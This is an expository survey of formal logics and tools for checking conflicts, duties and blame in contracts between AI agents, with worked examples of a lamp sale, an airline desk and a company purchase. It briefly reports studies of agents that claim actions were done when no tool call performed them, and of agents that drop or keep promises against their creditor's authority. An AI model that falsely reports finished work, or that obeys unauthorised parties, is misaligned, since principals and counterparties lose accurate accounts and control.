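The result is a finite automaton whose arrows show which actions lead from one state to another. In the basic cases, the leftover clause follows simple rules. If the money arrives, [paid]O(ship) leaves O(ship); otherwise it leaves ⊤, the clause that is always satisfied. If the agent ships, O(ship) leaves ⊤; otherwise it leaves the reparation. If the agent ships, F(ship) leaves the reparation; otherwise it leaves ⊤.

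Here is the method at work on the seller's two rules, [paid]O(ship) from the sale and [fraudAlert]F(ship) from the shop's policy:

| First step | Left of the sale | Left of the policy | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | ⊤ | ⊤ | No |
| paid | O(ship) | ⊤ | No |
| fraudAlert | ⊤ | F(ship) | No |
| paid & fraudAlert | O(ship) | F(ship) | Yes |

The three actions form seven non-empty sets, but whether the agent also ships in the first step makes no difference, since the duty and the ban both start at the next step. The full automaton has six states: the original pair of clauses, the duty alone, the ban alone, the duty and the ban together, a satisfied state and a violated state. The program reports the state labelled with both the duty and the ban, along with the step that leads to it, in which the money and the alert arrive at the same time.

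The clash is this rare only because each clause covers just the step after its event. A real policy would probably keep the ban in force after an alert. In CL this is [1\*][fraudAlert][1\*]F(ship), alongside [1\*][paid]O(ship). The events then no longer have to coincide. If the alert comes on Monday and the money on Tuesday, the agent is both required to ship on Wednesday and forbidden to. If the money comes on Monday and the alert on Tuesday, the agent must ship on Tuesday and the ban starts on Wednesday, so an agent that ships on time breaks neither clause.

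Fenech and colleagues prove that their method always stops and that it reports a conflict exactly when the contract has one by their definition. The guarantee covers only the formulas, so if someone leaves out the [1\*] in front of a clause, the program will correctly check a different contract from the one intended.

They also point out that contracts without internal conflicts may clash when combined. The seller's case is an example, and who can run the check matters more than when it is run. The seller's agent can test an offer against the shop's policy before signing, without showing the policy to anyone. The client's agent can't run this test because it has never seen the policy, and if it finds no conflicts in the shared contract, it still learns little about whether the parcel will be sent.

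### The airline check-in desk

Fenech and colleagues tried the method on a ten-clause contract between an airline and the company that runs its check-in desk. The crew must open the desk two hours before departure, check each passenger's passport details and luggage, issue a boarding pass, and close the desk 20 minutes before departure. It must not issue boarding passes after closing. The last clause sets a fine for every breach, so in CL the fine is the reparation for all the other duties and bans.

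The program found several problems. The main one was a state in which the crew was both required and forbidden to issue a boarding pass. The third clause required the crew, once the desk had opened, to give a pass to any passenger with correct details. It set no end to this duty, but the ninth clause banned issuing passes after the desk had closed. In the program's example, the desk opens and then closes at the moment a passenger presents the correct details. A similar clause about overweight luggage had the same flaw.

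To remove the conflict, Fenech and colleagues rewrote the duty so that it lasts only until the desk closes, and declared that closing the desk and accepting a passenger's details can't happen at the same time. They also had to state that two hours before departure comes earlier than 20 minutes before departure, because the program couldn't infer the order from the events' names.

They give no running time for this small case. They consider automatic repair impractical because a program could remove a conflict in many ways, most of which would make no sense at an airport. The seller's conflict is a smaller example of this difficulty. The shop could exempt flagged payments from the duty to ship, replace the duty with a refund, or drop the ban once it has the money. All three remove the conflict, but under the first the client may pay and receive nothing, and under the third the shop may send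 a lamp to a thief.

*CLAN*, by Fenech, Pace and Schneider, presents the program that carries out this analysis. *A Framework for Conflict Analysis of Normative Texts*, by Angelov, Camilleri and Schneider, adds a translator so that users can write the clauses in a restricted form of English. When the program finds a conflict, the system translates the example of that conflict back into English.

### More participants, many more combinations

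CL formulas don't name the participant who must act. This would cause false alarms in the sale, because the bank's agent may have to pay while somebody else must not. Bonifacio and Della Mura therefore attach participants' names to each operator in their tool, RECALL. A duty can apply to everybody, to one participant, or to one participant in relation to another, such as the carrier's duty to deliver to the buyer. RECALL reports no conflict if one participant must do something and a different one must not, but it does report one if everybody must do something that at least one participant must not do.

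They tested the tool on their longer version of the sale, which adds a carrier and has twelve clauses. Nine set out the deal, two are internal rules of the bank, and one is an internal rule of the carrier. The tool found that, at one point, the carrier was both required and forbidden to deliver the product. The carrier's internal rule banned delivery until the seller had paid the shipping costs, but under the contract the seller paid those costs to the bank, which passed them on only after delivery. In the formal version, the ban ends only when the seller pays the carrier, and that payment never occurs.

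Bonifacio and Della Mura fixed this by having the bank notify the carrier once the seller had paid, and by making both the duty and the ban depend on that notice. A second run found no conflicts. The bank's own rule against early payment had conflicted with the three-agent sale, but it caused no conflict here because this contract already makes the bank wait for the buyer to confirm delivery.

Naming the participants makes the search much larger. RECALL treats each combination of a doer, a deed and a recipient as a separate action, so n participants and m deeds give n × m × n actions. Any set of these actions might happen at once, so four participants and three deeds give 48 actions and 2⁴⁸ − 1 sets, or about 281 trillion. The tool skips sets irrelevant to the clause at hand, but the search still grows exponentially.

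To see how far this gets, Bonifacio and Della Mura generated random contracts and checked them on a two-core computer with 8 GB of memory. In the hardest tests they checked 100 contracts of each size:

| Participants | Deeds | Actions (n × m × n) | Checks that did not finish | Time for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 960 | 13 | Most under 30 seconds |
| 8 | 20 | 1,280 | 25 | All but 8 within 3 minutes |
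| 15 | 10 | 2,250 | 36 | All but 4 within 5 minutes, the longest 17 minutes |
| 18 | 10 | 3,240 | 81 | Up to 15 minutes |

Adding a participant requires more computation than adding a deed, because the check must consider each participant as both a possible doer and a possible recipient. With ten deeds, every check finished when there were five or six participants, but 20 out of 100 failed to finish when there were twelve.

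These figures are weak evidence about real contracts, as Bonifacio and Della Mura acknowledge, because random clauses may not resemble anything a lawyer would write. Better hardware would help only modestly, since in the worst case each extra action doubles the number of sets. Specifying who does what would help more. In the three-agent sale, clicking, paying and shipping each have one doer and one recipient, which leaves three actions and seven sets. If any agent could do any of these to any agent, there would be 27 actions and about 134 million sets. Checking a shopping deal between a few agents with fixed roles should therefore be easily feasible, but checking an open marketplace probably isn't.

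### Promises that the facts make incompatible

RECALL's rule that duties on different participants never conflict can miss real conflicts. Suppose the seller's agent must send a parcel out of the warehouse, and the agent that runs the warehouse must keep it inside. The tool reports no conflict because the duties fall on different participants, unless the drafter has declared the two actions incompatible regardless of who performs them.

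STIT logics, short for "seeing to it that", deal with this better. They describe what agents can bring about by their choices. The formula [i]p means that agent i sees to it that p (the brackets are unrelated to those in CL), □p means that p holds whatever anyone chooses, and ⊗ᵢp means that agent i ought to see to it that p. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a procedure that decides whether any such formula is valid. The procedure produces a proof if the formula is valid, and otherwise a small model in which the formula fails.

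One use for it is joint-fulfilment checking, which tests whether an agent can still meet all its duties given the facts. In their example, Yara has promised to return a borrowed hammer to Kai before noon (n) and to pick up a package for Lisa (p). The post office closes at noon, and if she goes there she can't reach Kai in time. The premises are:

- ⊗ᵧn, the duty to return the hammer
- ⊗ᵧp, the duty to pick up the package
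- □([y]p → ¬[y]n), the fact that she can't do both

The procedure derives ⊥ from these three premises. The two promises are consistent with each other, and the facts are consistent too, so the conflict appears only when all three are combined.

Lyon and van Berkel distinguish the joint-fulfilment check from two others. Duty checking determines what an agent must do. If Yara can reach Kai in time only on foot, for instance, she must walk. Compliance checking determines whether a choice the agent is considering would breach a duty. Consistency does not guarantee compliance, since a driver who must keep left but decides to keep right is in a consistent situation and still breaks the rule. It makes sense to run the joint-fulfilment check first, because contradictory premises, like the opposed duties in Chisholm's problem, make everything obligatory.

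The parcel in the warehouse shows how the logic handles conflicts between agents. The seller's agent ought to see to it that the parcel leaves, and the warehouse's agent ought to see to it that the parcel stays. In this version of the logic, each agent must then have a choice that guarantees its outcome. STIT logics also assume that agents choose independently, so any choice open to one can occur together with any choice open to another. Both agents could therefore make their guaranteeing choices at once, and the parcel would both leave and stay. The two duties are therefore inconsistent in this logic, even though neither agent is under both a duty and a ban.

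Lyon and van Berkel cite a result that deciding STIT formulas with several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without duties, so no method can be fast on all inputs. With one agent, the problem is NP-complete. Their logic covers only a single moment, so it can't follow a sale from click to delivery, and they leave conditional duties to later work. They describe the procedure but have not yet written a program for it, so nobody can say how long a typical check would take.

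### Dates, prices and ownership

CL has no arithmetic, so it cannot directly compare dates. Suppose the client's agent clicks on day 0 and the bank's agent must then transfer the money by day 2. Delivery takes at least three days, and the bank's internal rule forbids a transfer before the buyer confirms delivery. The bank's agent must therefore transfer the money by day 2 but may not do so before day 3. A drafter could turn each date into an event and state which dates exclude each other, but using a program that can compare numbers is much easier.

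*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* presents ContractCheck, a tool that finds conflicting duties in agreements to buy a company. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for dates, amounts and other values that make a set of formulas true. If no such values exist, the solver returns a group of formulas that can't all hold, and ContractCheck shows the corresponding clauses side by side.

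Each claim, meaning something that one party can demand of the other, has a variable d for the day on which the debtor performs it. The basic formula is:

d = −1, or (due date ≤ d ≤ limitation date, and the conditions for performing the claim hold)

The value −1 means that the debtor never performs. The limitation date is the last day on which the creditor can enforce the claim. The tool then checks whether the parties can perform each claim on its own, and whether the contract as a whole allows at least one possible course of events. In the second check, it prioritizes courses in which the parties do what they originally promised over those in which they fall back on refunds and compensation.

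In the smaller of two test contracts, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000, with payment and transfer due on day 28. One of its two mistakes is a clause saying that a bank owns the bakery as security for Eva's debts, which means she can't transfer it. The contract as a whole is still consistent in a narrow sense, because Chris can pay on day 28 and withdraw on day 29. The tool also checks single claims because a contract is useless if the buyer can only withdraw from it.

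The other mistake concerns Eva's guarantee that the bakery can produce 10,000 pretzels a day. Chris has 14 days after the transfer to complain, Eva then has 28 days to fix the problem, and if she fails, she has another 14 days to pay compensation. This process can last until day 84, but claims under the guarantee expire on day 70. The solver found a course of events in which compensation falls due on day 71, one day after the claims expire.

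The larger test used a template of 21 pages and about 11,300 words, counting its German and English versions together. The researchers planted five errors:

- The seller owns all the shares but guarantees only 90 per cent of them.
- Compensation starts at €20,000, but a cap limits the total to 1 per cent of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000, so the buyer can never receive any.
- One clause guarantees that nobody else has rights over the company's real estate, and the company has no real estate.
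- An additional payment can fall due before the seller has received the accounts on which it depends.
- Interest on the price begins after the last possible day for paying it.

ContractCheck found all five. It ran 109 checks, each taking at most 30 milliseconds. Together they took at most about a second and a half, counting each check at the longest time for its type.

This is fast enough for an agent to run on every draft, but the test favoured the tool because the same team chose the errors and designed the checks that found them. The team also translated the contract by hand into standard text blocks with formulas attached, and the running time excludes that work. They claim completeness only for the blocks and formulas they have defined. ContractCheck also doesn't reason about duties, permissions and bans as such, so the shop's fraud policy would have to be encoded another way, for example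 as a condition on shipping. For sales with dates and prices, an agent would benefit from using both kinds of tool.

### Conflicts that nobody has declared

CL's tools detect a conflict between two duties only if someone has listed the actions as incompatible. A person knows that a lamp can't be both in a van and on a shelf, but the program treats "ship" and "keepInStock" as unrelated names. Twenty actions make 190 pairs to check, and if the drafter misses an incompatible pair, the program may report that a contract has no conflicts when it does.

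A wrong entry is as bad as a missing one. The airline researchers removed their conflict partly by declaring, reasonably, that the desk can't close while a passenger presents documents. If the shop similarly declared that money and a fraud alert never arrive together, the program would no longer report the seller's conflict. But the conflict would still occur in practice, because payments set off fraud alerts. Lyon and van Berkel's logic is more flexible because it can derive an incompatibility from other facts, but somebody still has to supply those facts.

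Other conflicts depend on what words mean. Suppose the contract requires the agent to "ship" the item and the policy forbids it to "dispatch" anything after an alert. If the formal version treats these as two separate actions, no tool described so far will connect them. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of how well language models audit contracts, includes errors of this type, such as using several terms interchangeably without defining them or defining a key term differently in different places. The test also covers conflicting deadlines, which an SMT solver could handle once someone had extracted the dates.

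Language models can read such wording, and some researchers use them to propose conflicts. *ContraVis* (2026) connects the paragraphs of a contract in a graph and gives a model each paragraph together with its neighbours. The model suggests contradictions and the text that supports them, and an expert decides which are real. The two contract lawyers consulted for the design had described how hard it is to trace duties across distant provisions. This approach can connect "ship" with "dispatch", but it lacks the kind of guarantee that Fenech and colleagues prove, so a contract may contain conflicts even if the model suggests none.

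*Delta1 with LLM* (2026) combines a language model with formal proofs. Its contract example has five obligations, including exclusive supply and fixed pricing, and the program proves which of them must fail if the others hold. The language model then explains each result in commercial terms, for instance that fixed pricing is incompatible with the other four obligations as drafted. But one of the proof's premises is that the five obligations can't all hold. The proof is valid, but somebody still has to establish from the wording of the contract that this premise is true.

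## Who owes what at each moment, and who is to blame for a breach?

After signing, each agent needs to know whether it must act now or may wait. It can't tell from the flat list of duties in Propositional Contract Logic, but it can from the event-based model, which takes account of what has already happened.

Bartoletti and colleagues define duties relative to the set X of events that have happened so far. Participant A has a duty to perform event e when:

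- e belongs to A and has not happened yet;
- e is part of some configuration C, a set of events in which every credit has been repaid; and
- either X enables e in the ordinary way (X ⊢ e), or X enables none of the remaining events of C in that way and some events in C or X enable e on credit.

A participant counts as culpable in X if it has a duty there. Under the last condition, no participant has to act on credit while another event in the same configuration can occur without credit.

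When only the client's agent acts on credit, the clauses of the sale are ship ⊩ click, click ⊢ pay and pay ⊢ ship. The duties are then:

| Happened so far | Who is culpable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The client's agent, which must click | No event can go ahead in the ordinary way, and ship enables click on credit |
| click | The bank's agent, which must pay | click ⊢ pay |
| click, pay | The seller's agent, which must ship | pay ⊢ ship |
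| click, pay, ship | Nobody | No events remain |

The definition also covers events that happen out of order. If the bank's agent transfers the money before anyone clicks, the seller's agent must ship, and the client's agent owes its click only after that.

If the client's agent clicks and nothing else happens, only the bank's agent is culpable under the clauses above. If all three agents had promised to act on credit, the seller's agent would be culpable too. If only the client's and the seller's agents act on credit, both are culpable at the start. Once the client's agent clicks, the priority for ordinary enabling oddly removes the seller's duty until the bank's agent has paid. Bartoletti and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of duty are possible.

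"Culpable" is a strong word for this, since the client's agent is culpable at the start, before it has had any chance to click. The term means little more than that it is the agent's turn to act.

### Why someone is always responsible for a stalled deal

Bartoletti and colleagues prove that if a contract admits an agreement, then in every state either all participants have reached their goals or someone is culpable. We can see why by looking at the largest configuration. If all its events have happened, everyone's goals are met. Otherwise, we can list its events in an order that makes it a configuration and look at the first one that has not happened. Either the events before it enable it in the ordinary way, which makes it a duty, or the configuration enables it on credit. In the second case it is a duty unless some other remaining event can happen without credit, and then that other event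 is a duty. In both cases someone has a duty they have not performed, so they are culpable.

A culpable participant can always clear itself by performing its duties. These duties are its own events, and nothing in the model can stop it from performing them. New duties may follow, but the number of events is finite, so eventually it has no duties left.

Several participants can be culpable at once. A package holiday can illustrate one of Bartoletti and colleagues' examples. A client pays a deposit, a hotel and an airline each confirm on the promise that the other will, and an agency issues the tickets after both confirmations. Once the client has paid, the hotel and the airline are both culpable. If the airline then confirms, only the hotel remains culpable, and the agency owes nothing until the hotel confirms too.

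### Tracing a breach to a promise

To label each promise with its issuer, Bartoletti and Zunino add an operator, "a says p", meaning that participant a has issued p. It has three axioms:

- p → (a says p)
- (a says a says p) → (a says p)
- (p → q) → ((a says p) → (a says q))

With this operator, the seller's clause becomes "seller says ((bank says pay) ↠ ship)". Together with the other two clauses, it yields "seller says ship".

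Suppose an automated judge receives evidence that no parcel left the warehouse. In the logic, ¬ship means ship → ⊥, so the third axiom turns "seller says ship" into "seller says ⊥", which attributes the contradiction to the seller. No axiom allows anyone to derive ⊥ itself from "seller says ⊥", so the client's and the bank's promises remain consistent.

The judge should stop there, though, because anything follows from ⊥. The logic can also derive "seller says refund" and any other promise in the seller's name, and those invented promises could then trigger other participants' conditional promises.

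Bartoletti and Zunino's own judge program avoids this problem by working in a safer order. It waits until the buyer has opened a dispute and the contracts imply that the seller must send the item, then convicts the seller if the seller has not issued the statement "sent". The weak point is that the seller issues this statement itself. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that report an action as done when no tool call performed it. A seller's agent that did this would escape conviction, so the judge needs evidence from somebody else, such as the courier's scan.

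### When an action needs both sides

So far, each event has had one party who could always perform it alone. Delivery is different because somebody has to take the parcel. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) develops a two-party logic for such actions. It records what each party attempts at each step, and an action succeeds only if both attempt it. Accepting a delivery therefore counts as the client's attempt at it.

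The table applies their rules to three clauses about delivery, each addressed to the seller's agent:

| Who attempts the delivery | The seller must deliver | The seller must not deliver | The seller may deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Satisfied | Seller to blame | Satisfied |
| Only the seller | Client to blame | Satisfied | Client to blame |
| Only the client | Seller to blame | Satisfied | Satisfied |
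| Neither | Seller to blame | Satisfied | Satisfied |

A duty to deliver also binds the client's agent to accept. If neither side attempts the delivery, only the seller is to blame, because without the seller's attempt it would have failed whatever the client did. A ban on delivery is broken only if both sides take part in the delivery, and then only the seller is to blame.

A contract can be violated without either party being to blame. If one clause requires an action and another forbids it, any next step violates the contract, and Kharraz and colleagues blame neither side. So when the seller's shop forbids shipping after a fraud alert, the seller's agent is blameless if the ban is in the contract. If the ban is only an internal policy, the contract has no conflict, and an agent that obeys the policy is to blame for not shipping. That seems right, since the client never agreed to the policy.

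Both sides can also be to blame at once. Suppose the seller's agent must deliver a lamp and an invoice. It offers the lamp, which the client's agent refuses, and never delivers the invoice. The client is then to blame for the undelivered lamp and the seller for the missing invoice.

If the seller's agent fails to deliver but then makes reparation by refunding the money, the contract as a whole is satisfied. If it tries to refund the money and the client's agent rejects the payment, the client is to blame for the final violation, although the seller failed first. Kharraz and colleagues therefore also keep a mistake score, which counts the violations each side caused, including those later repaired. A client could use these scores to choose between two sellers' agents that both comply, one by delivering and the other by giving refunds. However, the scores count all violations equally, so sending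 an invoice late counts as much as losing the goods.

To check agents in advance, Kharraz and colleagues represent each side as a finite machine whose current state determines what it attempts. They turn the contract into an automaton with separate violation states for each side's fault, run it together with the machines, and check whether a violation state can be reached. They prove that this check finds a violation that is one side's fault exactly when the machines can produce one. The automaton grows linearly with the contract, or exponentially if the contract's clauses use regular expressions to describe patterns of events. Model checking takes time quadratic in the size of the automaton.

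Nobody can write down an AI agent's language model as a small finite machine, so an exhaustive check would cover only a simplified description of the agent. The blame rules don't need such a description, because they work on any record of what the two sides attempted.

### A permission for one side is a duty for the other

In the last column of the table, permission is a right. The seller's agent can never break its own permission to deliver, but the client's agent breaks it by refusing delivery. Pace and Schapachnik also treat permission as a right, but they require more of the other party. If A may perform an action that needs both sides, B must offer at least one option that includes the action, lets A meet all its duties and does not force A to do anything forbidden.

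In the fuller version of the bank example, the customer may withdraw money, may choose not to deposit any, must pay a fee and must not steal. The bank has to offer a way to withdraw money and pay the fee without depositing or stealing. If the only way to pay the fee involved stealing, the bank would be at fault, because it would have made it impossible for the customer to fulfil both duties.

An online shop could easily break this rule. Suppose a client's agent may cancel an order but must not share its principal's contacts. If the only cancellation form requires access to those contacts, the shop has violated the permission, even though its website has a cancel button.

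The two approaches differ when nobody attempts the action in question. If the shop removes the cancel button but the client's agent never tries to cancel, Pace and Schapachnik find a violation and Kharraz and colleagues do not. A judge who has only a log of attempts can apply Kharraz and colleagues' test but not Pace and Schapachnik's, which requires knowing what options the shop offered.

Some permissions cover only an attempt. For example, an agent that may bid in an auction has no right to win it. For such cases, Pace and Schapachnik suggest defining the attempt as a separate action and permitting that action.

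Their theory also shows why blame has to be part of the definition. "The seller must deliver" and "the client must take delivery" are both violated whenever no delivery takes place, and they differ only in who is responsible. If the logic recorded only whether a violation had occurred, the two clauses would be equivalent.

### Promises with a creditor

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act independently, took a different approach. In 1999 Munindar Singh set out a theory of social commitments in *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*. In the later *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), which means that the debtor promises the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. For example, C(seller, client, pay, ship) is the seller's promise to the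 client to ship after payment.

A commitment begins as conditional and becomes "detached", or unconditionally owed, once its condition comes true. The debtor satisfies it by delivering the result, and it expires if the condition can no longer come true. The debtor can cancel a conditional commitment without a breach, but cancelling a detached one violates it. So the seller's agent may withdraw before the money arrives but not afterwards. The creditor can release the debtor at any time. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, also lists delegation, in which another agent takes over as debtor while the original one remains ultimately responsible.

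Commitments that depend on one another stay conditional, so they don't replace contractual implication. But they do specify the creditor, which the "says" operator leaves out. The creditor matters most when someone tries to cancel a promise. If the bank's agent tells the seller's agent not to ship a lamp, the seller still owes it to the client, because the client is the creditor.

AI agents often misjudge who may release them from a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in a simulated company chat. In a typical run, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, the assistant promises to do so, and somebody later cancels. Only Alice, a person she names or a person authorised by company policy can release the assistant.

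The small and larger models made opposite mistakes. Without a stated policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after the person who had asked for it cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the condition was met. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol never made this mistake, but they dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs, respectively, when an unauthorised colleague told them to. Obedience to the colleague may not explain all of these failures, since the two models also dropped the promise in 31 and 17 per cent of runs in which nobody had cancelled it.

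Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep a ledger of their promises. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6 per cent of the promises that the requester or her delegate had cancelled, down from 67 per cent. But without a policy on who could cancel, the five models recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid in 42 to 85 per cent of runs. With both the ledger and a one-paragraph policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone. The chats were scripted, so the exact rates may not carry over to real offices. Still, the results suggest that an agent needs both a record of which promises are open and a rule about who may close them.

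Several current systems build records of who owes what into the software around the agents. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) combines a language for commitments with a language for the messages agents exchange. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a record for each delegated task that includes the task's current state, the version of the terms and each side's responsibilities.

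*Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to companies whose agents renegotiate deals in progress. In its main example, a road closure delays a delivery for which the buyer has promised to pay after acceptance. An agent proposing a new delivery date might omit this payment because it is not yet due. The program therefore takes the list of outstanding obligations, including conditional ones, from its ledger and rejects any amendment that leaves one out. In test cases designed to provoke such omissions, the outcome was correct 74 per cent of the time with this check and 32 per cent without it.

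### How deadlines change who is in breach

A duty that has no deadline can remain open forever. Watt, Goodenough and Wong (2023), in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, add deadlines in L4, a programming language for legal rules. Each rule names an actor, an action and a number of days. HENCE introduces the rule that follows if the actor complies, and LEST the one that follows if it does not. The sale could read:

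- *Click*: the client's agent MAY click WITHIN 7 DAY, HENCE *Transfer*
- *Transfer*: the bank's agent MUST transfer the money WITHIN 2 DAY, HENCE *Ship*
- *Ship*: the seller's agent MUST ship WITHIN 3 DAY, LEST *Refund*
- *Refund*: the seller's agent MUST refund WITHIN 5 DAY

The program keeps a list of active rules, each with a timer that starts when the rule takes effect. An action removes the matching rule and activates whatever follows that rule. Every timer drops by one each day. If time runs out on a duty, the program activates the reparation in its LEST clause. If the duty has no such clause, the contract stops in a breach state that records the actor at fault.

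Say the client's agent clicks on day 0. The bank's agent owes the transfer at once but is not in breach until day 2 has passed. If it pays on day 1, the seller's agent has until day 4 to ship. If the seller's agent doesn't ship by then, it can still avoid a breach by refunding the money by day 9. If it doesn't do that either, the program names it as in breach after day 9. If the bank's agent never pays, the program names the bank's agent after day 2, and the seller's agent never owes anything.

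Unlike the event-based model, L4 thus separates owing from being in breach, but it has gaps. Watt and colleagues could not yet express fixed calendar dates in it. In their main example, a loan agreement, they could not make a demand for immediate repayment cancel the other rules. L4 also allows a MUST and a SHANT, its word for a ban, to apply to the same action. An agent subject to both is in breach whatever it does, whereas Kharraz and colleagues would blame nobody. Each rule also has a single actor, so if the client refuses a parcel, the seller's agent would miss its deadline and take the blame.

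### Failed calls, hidden attempts and late messages

These definitions give different answers for some ordinary problems with AI agents. Suppose the bank's agent calls its payment tool on day 1 and receives an error. In the event-based model, *pay* has not happened, so the bank's agent remains culpable and can't clear itself, although the theory assumes it can. In L4, it will be in breach after day 2. Under the rules of Kharraz and colleagues, blame depends on the cause of the error. If the seller's account rejected the money, the seller is to blame because the bank's agent attempted to pay. If a payment network failed, neither side refused, but a two-party logic can't represent the network separately, so the drafter has to assign it to one of the parties.

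"Attempt" also needs a careful definition. Tang and colleagues count a promise as backed by action if the agent calls a suitable tool, without checking the details of the call. That test is reasonable for their purpose of detecting promises the agent did nothing to keep, but in a payment dispute it would clear an agent that sent the money to the wrong account. Some promises fail before any call because the agent has no tool that could carry them out. A judge would not have to wait for the deadline to blame the agent for making such a promise.

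Wang and colleagues separate the cause of a failure from responsibility for it. A road closure may cause a delay, but the carrier's responsibility depends on whether the contract excuses such events and whether there is valid evidence of the closure. Two faults may also combine so that removing either one alone would not have prevented the delay, which a judge who looks only at the last error in the log can miss.

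Blocked attempts are harder to handle. Suppose the contract forbids charging the client's card twice, but the seller's agent tries to do so and the client's agent blocks the second charge. Under the table's rules, the ban is satisfied because only one side attempted the charge. Most clients would still want to know about the attempt. The drafter could follow Pace and Schapachnik's suggestion and define the attempted charge as a separate action, then ban that too.

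When a delivery fails, the client is to blame if the seller's agent tried to deliver, and otherwise the seller is. Applying this rule requires a record of the attempt, which may exist only in the seller's own system. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that if two situations look the same in the available record but call for different verdicts, no fixed rule that relies on the record alone can judge both correctly. They therefore leave a judgment open when evidence is missing.

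Late messages can make even honest agents disagree about whether a breach has occurred. Suppose the bank's agent pays on day 1, but the seller's agent hears of it only on day 3. The three days for shipping end on day 4 if they run from the payment, or on day 6 if they run from the message. On day 5 the client's agent considers the seller in breach and the seller's agent disagrees, though each has applied the rule correctly to what it knows. *Tosca* (2017) describes the same problem for commitments, where agents that receive messages in different orders can disagree about which commitments hold.

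The logics don't resolve this disagreement, because the event-based model uses a single set of past events and L4 uses a single clock. Kharraz and colleagues require both sides to act in the same step, so a client's agent that accepts a delivery one step late counts as having refused it. They leave delayed interaction to future work. The contract therefore has to specify whether a deadline runs from sending or from receipt, whose clock counts, and how to treat silence. Wang and colleagues never treat silence or a missed reply as consent to new terms, and waiting for an answer does not suspend the old deadlines. If the seller's agent asks for two more days and hears nothing, it still has to ship by the original deadline.

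## Can contract wording be turned into logic without changing what it means?

Every method so far starts from formulas that somebody has to write from ordinary English. This is easy to overlook in the running example because its clauses contain little more than "click", "pay" and "ship". A real seller is more likely to promise to "ship promptly in good condition". Buyers and sellers usually manage well enough with such wording, but a program can't check it until a drafter settles several questions the wording leaves open.

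"Ship" could mean handing the parcel to a courier or getting it to the client's door. "Promptly" needs a number of days, an event that starts the count and a rule about weekends. "In good condition" needs a moment at which the condition counts, and somebody to judge it. The drafter also has to decide whether the clause creates one duty or two. CL applies duties and bans to actions, so the condition of the item has to become part of an action:

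- One duty: O(shipUndamaged) else O(refund)
- Two duties: (O(ship) else O(refund)) ∧ (F(shipDamaged) else O(repair))

The English wording supports both versions, but they lead to different results if the seller's agent sends a scratched lamp. Under the first, the agent has failed to perform and owes a refund. Under the second, it has met its duty by shipping the lamp but has broken the ban, so it owes only a repair.

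Now say the money arrives on a Friday and the drafter gives the seller three days. The seller's agent hands the lamp to a courier on Tuesday, and it reaches the client on Thursday with a crack that it did not have on Tuesday. The verdict depends on two further choices:

| Meaning of "promptly" | Condition counts at handover | Condition counts on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Within three calendar days | Late | Late and damaged |
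| Within three working days | No breach | Damaged |

If "ship" means delivery to the client's door, the lamp is late in all four cases. A program would apply any of these readings correctly, but the logic provides no basis for choosing between them.

A drafter who doesn't want to set a specific deadline for "promptly" can keep the word as an atom, a symbol that someone later marks true or false. The formula then matches the wording exactly, but the program can't determine on Monday whether the seller's agent may wait until Tuesday.

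Translators must also resolve ambiguous grammar, because a formula needs brackets where English has only commas. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2017 appeal over overtime pay at a dairy in Maine, which depended on one missing comma in a statute. The dairy settled with its drivers for $5 million. Wiles also shows how complicated a fully precise formula can be. A rule that anyone who is blond or isn't wearing a tie ought to leave the room needs eight variables and seven different predicates. Wiles expects that no lawyer will ever write such a formula, which is why researchers have turned to language models.

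### Language models as translators

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real non-disclosure agreements. The models had to decide whether a passage guarantees a statement, rules it out or does neither. The answers in an existing dataset reflected ordinary legal reading. When the team relabelled several hundred of these answers by strict logic, 89 changed to "neither", and only 18 changed from "neither" to something else.

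One passage, for example, lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other side disclosed it. This does not strictly imply that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. Many lawyers would never notice the gap, but a solver can't derive the second restriction from the first without an extra premise.

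The two human annotators disagreed on 19 per cent of the items, mostly over whether a passage guaranteed a statement or needed some unstated assumption. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.627. A logician settled the disputes. Translating a passage into a formula fixes what follows from it, whether a person or a machine does the translating. If careful readers disagree about what follows from almost one passage in five, even a better model has no agreed answer to match in those cases.

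Wang and colleagues then gave the task to five language models in several ways. In the simplest, the model read the text and answered. In another, it translated the passage and the statement into first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there is" to propositional logic, and then answered as if it had run a solver on the formulas. In a third, an actual SMT solver computed the answer from the translation.

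| Model | Model reads the text | Model translates and answers | Model translates, solver answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neither" would have scored 48 per cent. Only Claude scored higher with the solver than with plain reading. Part of the loss came from code that didn't work. After three rounds of repair, 29 per cent of Llama's programs and 24 per cent of DeepSeek's were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's.

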